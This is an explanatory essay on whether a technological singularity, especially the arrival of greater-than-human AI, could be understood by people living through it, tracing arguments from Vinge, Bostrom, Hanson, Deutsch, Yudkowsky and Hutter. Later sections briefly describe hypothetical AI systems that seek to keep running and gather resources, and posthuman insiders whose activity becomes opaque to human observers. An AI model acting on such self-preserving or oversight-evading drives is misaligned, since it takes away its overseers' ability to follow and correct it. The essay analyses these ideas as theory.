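# Whether Transformative Technological Change Can Be Understood as It Happens

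## The claim that a singularity cannot be understood

A technological singularity is a hypothesised change in human affairs so fast or so deep that the models people relied on before it stop working. Most versions centre on greater-than-human intelligence, usually artificial intelligence (AI). The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. Very few people who apply it to history expect anything to become infinite. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, notes that writers have used the term inconsistently and that researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend) no longer use it much.

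Some people who expect a singularity think that those living through it could not understand it. Others expect something more like a faster industrial revolution, which would be hard to keep up with but possible to follow. The disagreement is hard to settle as it stands because "understand" can refer to several abilities and because successive authors changed the claim.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

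Discussions of this claim usually start with a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, some time before von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary in the 1958 *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, Ulam recalled that they had talked about technology progressing ever faster towards "some essential singularity" in history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

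Ulam's sentence is thin evidence for what von Neumann thought. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, and he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it (Ulam 1957). In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, not even an infinite one. One sentence is not enough to tell whether von Neumann meant anything so exact. If the sentence is taken at face value, he expected human life in its present form to stop. Ulam recorded nothing about whether the people alive at the time would know why.

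The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) later set out the reasoning as three premises: AI will reach human level, soon afterwards it will surpass the most intelligent human, and soon after that it will surpass the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop.

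None of these premises is about comprehension. Good's remark that human intelligence would be "left far behind" is about relative ability. He also predicted that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition makes sense only if people could understand at least some of what the machine told them.

The claim that a singularity cannot be understood comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In an interview that *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) published after his death, Vinge recalled using the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982. He used it in print in January 1983, in an opinion column for the magazine *Omni*, where he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and said the world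 after it would be beyond human understanding. The comparison also implied a limit on prediction, since at the singularity inside a black hole the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down", in a line of Stephen Hawking's that the Long Now Foundation quotes in its account of the metaphor.

Ten years later Vinge stated the idea most fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. In the slightly changed magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 by one of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. Such minds would speed up progress, including the development of still more capable minds. He called the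 event "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

The same essay contains Vinge's best-known image, the "opaque wall across the future", in a passage about science-fiction writers. Earlier writers could place unknowable things millions of years away, but those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully found that their stories ran into the unknowable quite soon. The passage is about the difficulty of forecasting events, not of understanding them as they happen. By 1995 Vinge no longer qualified the claim. Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, quotes him explaining that he chose the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

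Vinge probably did not mean this literally, even then. When Kelly offered him an imaginary return ticket to any date, he chose fifty years ahead because he would bring back good information whether or not a singularity had happened. In the 1993 essay he had also listed signs that the event was coming, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. He thought the final trigger would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, yet he still offered guesses about the world afterwards. In a later interview with Blaschke he called that world "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity", which limits the claim to people living before the singularity. In 2008 he allowed that the point might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

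Vinge also distinguished his version of the singularity from von Neumann's. In the interview with Orban, he described von Neumann's version as progress too fast for people to understand. In Vinge's version, the obstacle is the presence of minds more capable than any human's. More time or a good summary would help a person who cannot keep up with events, but neither would close a gap in ability. In the magazine Reason, Vinge illustrated this gap with the example of a flatworm trying to understand opera.

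### Several claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the idea a proper examination. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment; thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week public discussion followed on a mailing list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used his comment to separate three things that people had been calling the singularity:

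- **Verticality:** technological change becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates intelligence greater than human.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody beforehand can know what the world will be like afterwards.

Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe that change would become nearly vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the future would be unpredictable. Vinge had not said whether all three were part of the definition of a singularity. If the first two happened but the future stayed partly predictable, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom regarded this as a question about words, but thought it worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

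His objection to Unpredictability was more substantial. The claim is that people know little about the world after a singularity and could not know more. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the event go well, because they could not connect present actions with later results. In *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing list post, Bostrom proposed keeping "singularity" for the event itself and calling the unpredictability "the horizon", partly so that people would stop using "singularity" as an excuse to close the discussion.

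Anders Sandberg, another participant, had divided the idea differently, into three types that the writer Damien Broderick described in his own comment. A singularity could be a transcension, in which people turn themselves into something wholly different and unknowable; an inflexion point, where an S-shaped curve of progress begins to slow; or a prediction horizon, the date beyond which an observer can say little about the future. These types have quite different consequences for understanding. A well-informed person could live through an inflexion point and understand nearly everything except, perhaps, that the slowdown had begun. A prediction horizon moves forward with the observer, so years that lie beyond it today may become predictable later.

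In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, from accelerating change to a crisis of excessive complexity, and remarked that Vinge's 1993 essay alone mixes several. Only one of the nine, the prediction horizon, is a claim about what anyone can know, and it concerns what they can know in advance.

Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity, based on accelerating change, an event horizon and an intelligence explosion. He argued that their core claims support one another but their strong versions tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends a smooth curve of progress to predict when future technologies will arrive is making predictions about a period that a strict believer in the event horizon considers entirely unpredictable.

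*Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012), an entry in the reference pages of the forum LessWrong, gives a short argument for the horizon, which is that a person who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be a superintelligence too. That seems right, but it rules out only complete foresight of a more capable mind's choices. It leaves open whether people could foresee some of them, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened and why.

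### Four kinds of understanding, and prediction

Understanding a change can mean at least four things: noticing that it is under way, tracking its pace, explaining its causes, and judging its significance, or what it will have mattered for. A person can do one of these without the others. A change is legible if the people living through it can notice, track and explain it. This definition leaves out significance because significance depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

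Predicting an event means saying beforehand that it will happen, which is different from understanding it. In the 1998 exchange, the physicist Michael Nielsen remarked, while discussing how social, political and economic institutions might develop, that "understanding does not necessarily imply predictability".

In an epidemic, doctors notice an unusual cluster of illness, laboratories identify the virus, and epidemiologists establish how it spreads and roughly how fast. They may have the causes entirely right and still forecast badly. Cases that double every five days multiply by 4,096 in sixty days, while cases that double every six days multiply by 1,024. An error of one day in the doubling time therefore changes the two-month forecast by a factor of four, even before accounting for people who stay home because the news frightened them. It may take years to learn whether the outbreak was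 a bad winter or the start of a permanent new disease.

Prediction is also possible without understanding. Farmers relied on the seasons long before anyone could explain them. In his 1998 comment, Bostrom suggested that people might correctly infer what a superintelligence would try to bring about, and so know in the abstract how the world would end up, without any sense of what living in it would be like. A forecast can also be right about the size of a change without describing its content. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes the argument that we can expect the ideas of superintelligent beings to cause profound changes without knowing what those ideas will be.

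Nielsen also proposed that an event is predictable if one need not give every possible outcome the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but an informed observer could think it very likely. By this modest standard, "completely unknowable" is an extreme claim, because it means that nobody has grounds for thinking any one future more likely than another. The laws of physics already rule some futures out. A weaker and more credible claim is that forecasts would become much less reliable than people are used to.

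### Whose understanding

The claim also needs to specify who cannot understand the singularity, since some people may understand a change that others do not. In Hanson's exchange, Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about the future of intelligent systems, said he preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He thought most people had already reached that horizon, since they had no working model of the society around them and would find a future of smarter machines about equally confusing. But he thought research organisations might build increasingly accurate models of the same system. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected that if a small part of humanity went "beyond view", the rest would barely be aware of it.

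Specialists are the obvious people to explain a change, though each may see only the part closest to their own work. An institution such as a statistical office can measure the output of an entire economy, which no individual can do, but it publishes the figure late and may be counting the wrong things. The public notices a transformation through jobs, prices and products, often without knowing its causes. Augmented minds complicate the question because the observer changes too. An observer whose thinking sped up along with events might find them easy to follow even if an unaltered observer did not.

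Much of the dispute goes away once one of these is specified. People with no access to good information would almost certainly fail to understand a singularity, but this is not very interesting, because the same is true of most changes. If everyone's abilities rose as fast as the difficulty of what they were trying to understand, the claim would be false almost by definition. The claim is most substantive when applied to unaugmented people, alone or in institutions, who have good information and are trying to keep up.

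### What would count as evidence

A failed forecast is only weak support for the claim that people living through a singularity cannot understand it, unless the forecaster also misdescribed what was already happening. A successful forecast is weak evidence against the claim, because a trend can continue for reasons nobody understands. Dated statements made during a change are more useful, because researchers can check them against later records. If informed observers who had the data missed a transformation until it was over, misjudged its speed by a large factor, or settled on causes that later research rejected, each failure would support the claim for one kind of understanding. If most of them identified the change while it was happening, estimated its pace roughly correctly, and gave causes that still stand, that would be strong evidence against the claim for changes of that speed.

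The second result is easy to produce with hindsight, because in any period somebody will have said something that turned out to be correct. It therefore matters how many informed contemporaries agreed, and whether a reader at the time could have told which of them to believe. The comparison with slow change also matters, because people often misjudge the significance of gradual developments, and a failure that is equally common in slow periods is not evidence that speed prevents understanding.

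Understanding something late is different from being unable to understand it. Specialists might not follow a development in the month it happens but understand it after two years of study. That delay may be serious, particularly if decisions could not wait, but it is closer to von Neumann's worry than to Vinge's. If they still cannot follow it after patient explanation and as much time as they want, that supports Vinge's version.

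Past industrial and scientific revolutions can help show whether rapid change prevents people from understanding it. They are only weak evidence about whether superior intelligence would do the same, because none of them involved minds more capable than human ones. Evidence on that question has to come from fields where machines already outperform the people who work in them, and from whether those people can work out why the machines' results are right when they have time to study them.

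## Whether ordinary minds can understand more capable ones

Vinge's claim is about a gap in ability, which he usually explained by comparing humans to an animal. In a *Wired* interview that a blog reposted as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), he imagined a time machine that brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century. Twain would "come up to speed in a day or two" and probably have a very good time, but nobody could bring a goldfish up to speed. Vinge said that people could understand the unexpected consequences of past inventions once they happened, but that after smarter-than-human minds arrived, people would be in the goldfish's position.

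### The goldfish argument

Twain has never seen a computer, but he can read, ask questions and compare what he hears with what he already knows. The goldfish lacks the ability to use information, so telling it more does not help. The two cases show that a gap can be in information or in the ability to use it, but they do not show which kind separates people from posthumans, meaning minds much more capable than present-day human ones, whatever they are made of. The argument depends on a premise about which kind it is, and that premise needs separate support.

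Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. To show that speed would not turn one into the other, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would reach any human insight. If not, extra time might not help a person follow a strongly superhuman mind either. He also expected such minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves and to communicate far faster than speech allows, making it hard to tell where one self ended and another began. That would be strange, but readers can follow his short description of it.

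Bostrom drew on psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and concepts a person has acquired, and fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw processing power. A gifted child brought from ancient Rome to the present could grow up to do whatever modern people do, because the Romans lacked only the crystallised kind. Modern people moved to an era of superintelligence would lack both, and no amount of education would make them equals. But people can understand ideas they could never have come up with themselves, as many do when they learn calculus at school.

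The goldfish comparison is also reasonable only as a picture of failing to explain a change. A goldfish in a bowl does not notice that the people beside it are holding a conversation, but people would very likely notice if more capable minds were rearranging their economy. They could also measure parts of the change that they could not explain.

### Hanson's threshold

In the 1998 exchange, Hanson rejected the goldfish argument's premise that intelligence is a single scale on which no creature can understand another well above it. He thought this ignored most findings about minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. In his view, a mind's ability to understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds in general. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems,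 which can express only a few kinds of claim, and general ones, which can express a very wide range. Humans crossed that line when they acquired language, but goldfish never did. A goldfish does not understand other goldfish either, so its failure to understand people has little to do with how far ahead of it they are.

Computers show what such a threshold can look like. A machine is universal if it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A home computer from the 1980s is universal in this sense, but a simple pocket calculator is not. Nobody knows how to build a machine that computes things a universal machine never could. Even quantum computers only do some of the same calculations much faster. If comprehension works the same way, there is only one threshold, and people are already past it.

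The argument depends on whether it does work the same way. In Hanson's favour, people have learned a great deal about things evolution never prepared them for. He mentioned quantum computers, which researchers had come to understand quite well after a few years of serious attention. But people who all have language differ greatly in what they manage to learn, and some never master a subject that their classmates pick up in a term. Someone who believes in the threshold can say that more time or better teaching would have been enough. That is sometimes true, but nobody has shown that it always is. Hanson also wrote that some "really stupid" computer programs could understand nearly anything if people explained it in enough detail, which stretches "understand" to include following instructions.

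### Insects, and the argument from goals

Finney (1998), a programmer who joined the mailing-list discussion, was willing to accept the comparison with lower creatures. He argued that insects probably do not understand anything, but that evolution has built a model of the world into their behaviour. A butterfly treats any large animal as a possible threat, which is correct for people, since they do sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches live among humans very successfully without predicting most of what humans do. Finney concluded that people might be able to predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour, "just as ants are able to do with humans".

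Finney chose insects that survived, which weakens his argument. In the 1870s the Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded, and within about thirty years it was extinct, probably because settlers had ploughed and irrigated the river valleys where it laid its eggs. Farming affected the locust more than anything else people did, but the locust's model of the world did not include it. Insects adapt to insecticide because the vulnerable ones die and the resistant ones breed, so correcting a mistake takes many deaths. Finney's point is sound for small, repeated encounters, but it is much less reassuring about a large change that happens once. Unlike insects, people can revise their beliefs within a lifetime, so his argument is best read as setting a minimum, which is that even a creature that understands nothing can make some predictions.

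Bostrom argued that the values of a superintelligence with very advanced technology would largely determine what the world became, because it could arrange the world more or less as it wished. People would create the superintelligence or become it, so they could influence its values. If they made no serious mistake, it would start with its creators' values, and Bostrom saw no reason why it would abandon the most fundamental of them merely because it was intelligent. An observer who knew what the most influential people valued at the time could therefore draw up a short list of possible outcomes. Bostrom's "track hypothesis" was that once events favoured one value, the future would run along a track towards a world that contained as much of that value as possible.

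He expected that people could predict some things about a superintelligence even without knowing its values, such as that it would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, economic theory could help predict how they would behave.

The condition about mistakes is important. Bostrom himself remarked that a superintelligence could exist for the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, and that the only implausible part was why anybody would build one. Someone might build one by accident. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described giving a machine the values its makers intend as a very hard and unsolved problem, which makes the creators' values a poorer guide than he had suggested in 1998. Even a correct list of a machine's values may not be enough to predict what it will do. For example, it might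 be extremely difficult to work out what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure. Still, knowing the purpose of an action is a large part of explaining it, so someone who knows what a more capable mind is trying to do has a chance of making sense of its steps afterwards, including steps they would never have thought of.

### Vinge's softened claim

The replies surprised Vinge a little. He was used to hearing that human-level machines were impossible, but this group most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He started from the propositions that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of the claim and thought it very credible.

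He admitted that he had no "killer argument" for the stronger form, which contradicts Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly. His intuition was that Hanson was wrong, but he said that several of his reasons for it relied on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on analogies with distributed computer systems.

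He then conceded that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. It would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, because an enormous amount of work would happen unconsciously and the conscious part would use the results to make decisions. A human could presumably talk with the conscious part but could not learn from it where its intuitions came from. The superhuman might not know either, much as a chess grandmaster cannot fully explain why a move looks right. If so, the barrier to understanding lies mostly between a conscious mind and its own unconscious processes, a barrier people already have.

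In *Singularity*, posted on the first full day of the open discussion, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still seemed to like the word. Hanson found the new wording hard to object to and turned to timing. Most thoughtful people, he argued, would agree that their descendants a billion years from now might be very difficult to imagine. But Vinge was suggesting that a comparable change could come within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted an analysis that supported this. He did not get one that satisfied him, and by 16 September he had given up on a focused debate, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). That selection of the posts ends with a joke by Mitchell Porter, who announced that he had settled the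 open questions by flipping a coin, and that a superintelligence would indeed be incomprehensible.

The softer claim is easier to defend because it commits Vinge to much less. "Qualitatively less understandable" could mean that specialists would need decades to understand what once took them years, or that no concept a human can form would ever fit. Vinge did not say which he meant, and only the second fits the goldfish comparison.

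Vinge did not keep to the softer wording either. Three days after restating it on the mailing list, he wrote that the change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". A chimpanzee can understand far more about people than a goldfish can. In a research centre, it recognises its keepers, learns their routines and can often tell what they are about to do, although it has no idea what the research is for. If posthumans were to people as people are to chimpanzees, people could observe much of their behaviour. After conceding that he could not prove the strong claim, Vinge went on using it in talks and interviews. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of a later talk, Brand reports that Vinge still called the far side of the singularity unknowable, and in 2008 Vinge told Orban that he was probably more firmly on the side of the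 event horizon than most people.

### Cognitive closure and universal explainers

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, described a kind of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Closure varies between kinds of mind, so a monkey may grasp something that a rat cannot, and a person something that a monkey cannot. A property that is closed to one kind of mind may still be natural, and quite simple for another kind to understand.

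McGinn argued that some property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot come to understand it. Introspection reveals only experiences, and observing the brain reveals only tissue and electrical activity, so neither shows how the two are linked. He thought inference could not help either, because a theory built to explain observations of the brain would never need to mention consciousness. Although McGinn was not writing about superior minds, the general idea extends easily to Vinge's question. Every other animal is limited in the concepts it can form, and since humans are also evolved animals, it would be surprising if they had no such limits. A posthuman might do much of its thinking with concepts beyond those limits.

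Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, objected to the comparison with animals because monkeys not only fail to understand electrons but cannot ask about them, and so are not puzzled by them. People can ask about consciousness, and they can ask what a posthuman is doing. It is hard to name a question that people have stated clearly and whose answer is known to be beyond all of them. This lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, since an answer that nobody could understand would never have been recorded as an answer.

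People facing a problem also find it very hard to tell whether it is closed to them or merely difficult. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something people could never know. About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that people could identify a star's elements from its light. Comte was wrong about what evidence people could obtain, not about what concepts they could grasp, so his mistake does not refute McGinn. But it is a reason to distrust claims that a limit has been reached.

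Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He reasons that a human brain with pencil and paper, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that a physical object can. A more capable mind could therefore surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with tools. If a posthuman had an explanation that people could never grasp, even with more speed and memory, then understanding it would have to involve something other than computation. Deutsch regards that idea as an appeal to the supernatural.

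The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. Deutsch has to distinguish universal explainers from universal computers, because the computers of 2011 were universal and did not explain anything. He does not claim to know what a program needs in order to explain things. He conjectures that this ability is either complete or absent, and a reader may find that attractive without thinking that the argument establishes it.

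Bostrom had pointed out in 1998 that universality might matter little in practice. If a superintelligence is computable, people could in principle do everything it does by simulating it step by step. Suppose it performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a common rough estimate for the human brain. One person working by hand at one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its thought. All eight billion people alive, dividing the work perfectly and making no errors, would need about 35 hours. None of them would need to understand the result. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without knowing any Chinese. Philosophers still dispute what this shows about machines, but most agree that the man does not understand the conversation. Bostrom concluded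 that it might be least misleading to call a superintelligence qualitatively superior.

### What fits into one head and one lifetime

Much of this disagreement comes from mixing up two questions: whether humans could understand an explanation at all, and whether one person could hold it in memory and finish it in a lifetime.

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day gets through about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. That reader could not finish a longer explanation in that time, even if every sentence in it were simple. Short-term memory is a tighter limit. Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, estimated that adults can hold about four separate items in mind at a time. People can handle more by grouping items, as when an experienced doctor thinks of a dozen symptoms as one disease. Understanding a long argument is largely a matter of finding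 such groups, and some arguments may not contain any.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The End of Science?*, object to drawing conclusions about human knowledge from the limits of an unaided brain. They distinguish representational access, which is having an accurate theory of something, from imaginative understanding, which is grasping the theory intuitively. Quantum mechanics is the standard example, because physicists have a theory that makes extremely accurate predictions, but few would say they can picture what it describes. People extend their minds with writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and one another. They also use metaphors to reason about unfamiliar things in terms of familiar ones, as when physicists treated an electric current as the flow of a fluid. Because people can keep combining these aids in new ways, nobody can work out in advance what the limits of the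 extended mind are.

That is a good answer to anyone who says that a limit must exist and is close, but it does not show that there is no limit. It also suggests that people trying to understand a posthuman might have an accurate theory of parts of its behaviour and a few helpful metaphors, and still feel that they did not really get it. Whether this counts as understanding was already debated in physics.

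A more capable mind might also help people understand it. Twain would catch up in a couple of days only if somebody sat down with him and chose good examples. People, unlike the goldfish, can learn from a teacher, and a posthuman might be a very good one if it wanted to be understood. Its pupils would still need some way to tell a fair simplification from a self-serving one.

By dividing the labour, groups may also understand things that no individual can. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 discussion, said he had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He thought companies were in effect superhuman minds already, since their chief executives base decisions on more work than any individual could do. Hanson similarly said that one person can cope with only so much complexity, but he saw no such limit for people working together. An example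 from mathematics is the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of one branch of algebra. The proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about a hundred authors. Very few people know the whole proof well, and some of them have spent decades writing a shorter version so that the knowledge is not lost when they die.

One team can understand an aircraft's engines and another its hydraulics, and each needs to know only a little about the other's work, because engineers designed the aircraft in parts that can be understood mostly separately. Simon (1962) observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* that many complex systems consist of parts that interact weakly, and that if important complex systems exist without this structure, they may largely escape people's observation and understanding. A posthuman designer that could keep a whole machine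 in mind at once would have less reason to divide it into separate parts.

Evolution need not produce designs with tidy parts either. In the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson used random variation and selection to configure a computer chip to tell two musical tones apart. The circuit worked, but it relied on physical effects that human designers normally avoid, and some cells with no apparent connection to the output still affected it. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out much of how it operated, but this took considerable effort for a circuit of at most a hundred cells. In his 1998 replies, Vinge listed a move towards this kind of engineering as a sign of an approaching singularity. He expected that the most powerful systems might soon be best described in biological terms, and that people would accept some animal-like unpredictability in very large systems because it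 would make them more reliable.

*Re: The Singularity*, a post to the same mailing list, suggests that ordinary minds could understand a faster and larger mind in principle and eventually in detail. The post maintains that this would still be understanding, even though the details might be out of date by then, as if an old processor were trying to break codes that a much newer one changed every day.

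Checking an answer is often easier than finding or explaining it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed a meeting of the American Mathematical Society that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the answer in a few minutes without knowing how to find such factors. People might likewise be able to confirm many of a more capable mind's results without knowing how it found them, but only results that are easy to check.

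### Predicting the win without the moves

An observer may be able to predict what a more capable mind will achieve without being able to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a much weaker opponent. A spectator cannot predict every move Kasparov will make, because anyone who could would play as well as he does. But the spectator can be very confident that Kasparov will win, because they believe he is trying to win and is good at it.

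The spectator cannot predict Kasparov's moves but does not regard them as random, as Yudkowsky explained in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). Suppose the spectator writes down honest probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves, and a machine then replaces Kasparov and picks moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator would be just as uncertain about the next move, but the machine would play much worse than Kasparov, so the spectator should no longer expect Kasparov's side to win.

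Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a gap of 400 points the power of ten is 10<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, which is about 0.91. That is not quite a 91% chance of winning, because draws count too: 86 wins, 10 draws and 4 losses in a hundred games would give the same figure. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.76 and a gap of 800 about 0.99.

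Forecasting the moves is much harder than forecasting the result. Suppose a spectator can narrow each of the stronger player's moves to three candidates but cannot choose between them. Over 40 moves, even if the spectator is told the opponent's replies, there are 3<sup>40</sup> possible sequences, or about 12 billion billion. The spectator gives the actual sequence a probability of less than one in ten billion billion, but still correctly expects the stronger player to score 0.91. A wider gap in strength usually makes the result easier to forecast and the moves harder.

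A weaker chess player who can't predict a stronger player's moves can often follow an annotated game afterwards and see why a surprising sacrifice worked. So people may be able to explain what a more capable mind did even if they couldn't have predicted it.

Elo ratings are reliable because chess provides information that is often missing elsewhere. Players have records of many earlier games against opponents of known strength, the rules define winning, and everyone watching knows that both players want to win. Under these conditions, a player rated 400 points above his opponent has an expected score of 0.91. If he may have accepted a bribe to lose, and can lose whenever he likes, his expected score is 0.91 multiplied by the probability that he is honest. With a 90% chance of honesty, that is 0.82. With a 50% chance, it is about 0.46, which is below the 0.50 expected between honest players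 of equal strength. Greater skill barely helps, since an 800-point gap with the same 50% chance still gives just under 0.50.

The goals of posthumans might be the most uncertain thing about them. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources. Similarly, most chess plans go better if the player keeps the queen. An observer could therefore expect a capable system to try to keep running and acquire resources, even without knowing its ultimate goal. But the observer would still not know what the system would use those resources for.

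People would also care about matters the forecast does not cover. Someone playing Kasparov can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which of their pieces will be left at the end. Knowing that a more capable mind will get what it wants helps people predict the outcome if they know what it wants. Otherwise, they learn mainly that the outcome will be hard to prevent.

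## How speed and position change what an observer can follow

Unlike a gap in ability, a gap in speed is a problem only for observers who do not speed up as well. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) explored what fast and slow observers would see by imagining a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world, like an online game populated by scans of human brains. He calls the programs insiders. Outsiders are biological humans who watch from the ordinary world and still think at normal speed.

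Hutter uses "singularity" only for infinite change in a finite time, which he expects the laws of physics to prevent. But he thinks turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would come reasonably close to a singularity, because today's computers are so far from the physical limits.

### Watching from outside

In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient computers, which speeds up their society. For a while outsiders can record what happens and replay it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. If the insiders live ten times as fast as people do, one calendar day of recordings takes ten days to watch at a comfortable speed. An outsider who started on 1 January and never stopped watching would only have reached early February by the end of the year.

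That would be too late to respond to most events, but outsiders could still explain them, since historians usually work at a much longer delay. Ten outsiders could also keep up by dividing the recordings among themselves, though somebody would have to combine their reports. Dividing the work becomes hopeless if the insiders run a million times faster, and Hutter expects the recording equipment itself to fail eventually. Outsiders could then monitor only coarse statistics, such as how much heat the computers gave off, and would learn little about what was happening inside.

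Hutter doubts that outsiders at this stage would still connect what they saw with intelligence. They might well be unable to detect it from measurements alone, but their own society would have built the first of these computers and would presumably remember why.

Hutter allows that insiders might also choose to explain themselves slowly, but he thinks intelligent interaction would become impossible after a brief period because a human brain can absorb only so much. Insiders would also need patience. If an outsider takes a minute to reply, an insider running a thousand times faster waits about 17 hours. At a million times faster, the wait is nearly two years, roughly as long as a merchant in seventeenth-century London might wait for an answer from India. Outsiders could try to keep up by adding hardware to their brains, but Hutter expects the artificial part to do more and more of the thinking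 until the biological part is superfluous. He regards this as a gradual way of becoming an insider.

An outward explosion, in which insiders turn more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency, would be worse for outsiders. They would have to compete with the insiders for resources, and could probably only flee until the expansion caught up with them. They might still understand quite well that the insiders were expanding and taking the resources.

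*Hutter on Singularity*, a reply on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, compares these outsiders with foragers who lived outside farming societies and farmers who lived outside industrial cities, since change was faster on the inside in those cases too. But a farmer could move to Manchester and learn how people lived there, while Hutter's outsider can join the insiders only by acquiring a different kind of mind.

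Even a perfect recording helps only if the viewer can understand it. Hutter says that if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, outsiders could replay the virtual world in slow motion and follow what happened. He thinks humans are probably far below any such limit, though he cannot rule out that they are close to it.

### Signals that look like noise

Hutter supports his pessimism about outsiders with an argument from information theory. A virtual society would have good reasons to compress its information, such as saving memory. Compression removes regularities. For example, a message of one letter repeated a million times becomes a short instruction to print that letter a million times. A message with no regularities left cannot be shortened further and looks exactly like random noise. A society that got better at compression might therefore look more and more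 like noise from the outside.

The mathematics is right, but it applies to the signal and not to its meaning. A well-compressed children's story looks almost random without the right program to open it. Encrypted traffic between a bank and a customer also looks like noise, though it may concern a payment of twenty pounds. People who cannot read these messages lack the program or key, which someone could give them. To show that the insiders' affairs were incomprehensible, Hutter would need a reason other than compression to think that people could not understand the decoded messages.

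The argument is stronger as a claim about whether outsiders would notice a signal at all. If they picked up a perfectly compressed signal without knowing its source, they might not realise that anyone had sent it. But perfect compression is an ideal. No general method can find the shortest version of every message, and engineers deliberately add some regularity back so that receivers can detect errors. Even a society whose messages all looked like noise would need power and factories, which are hard to hide.

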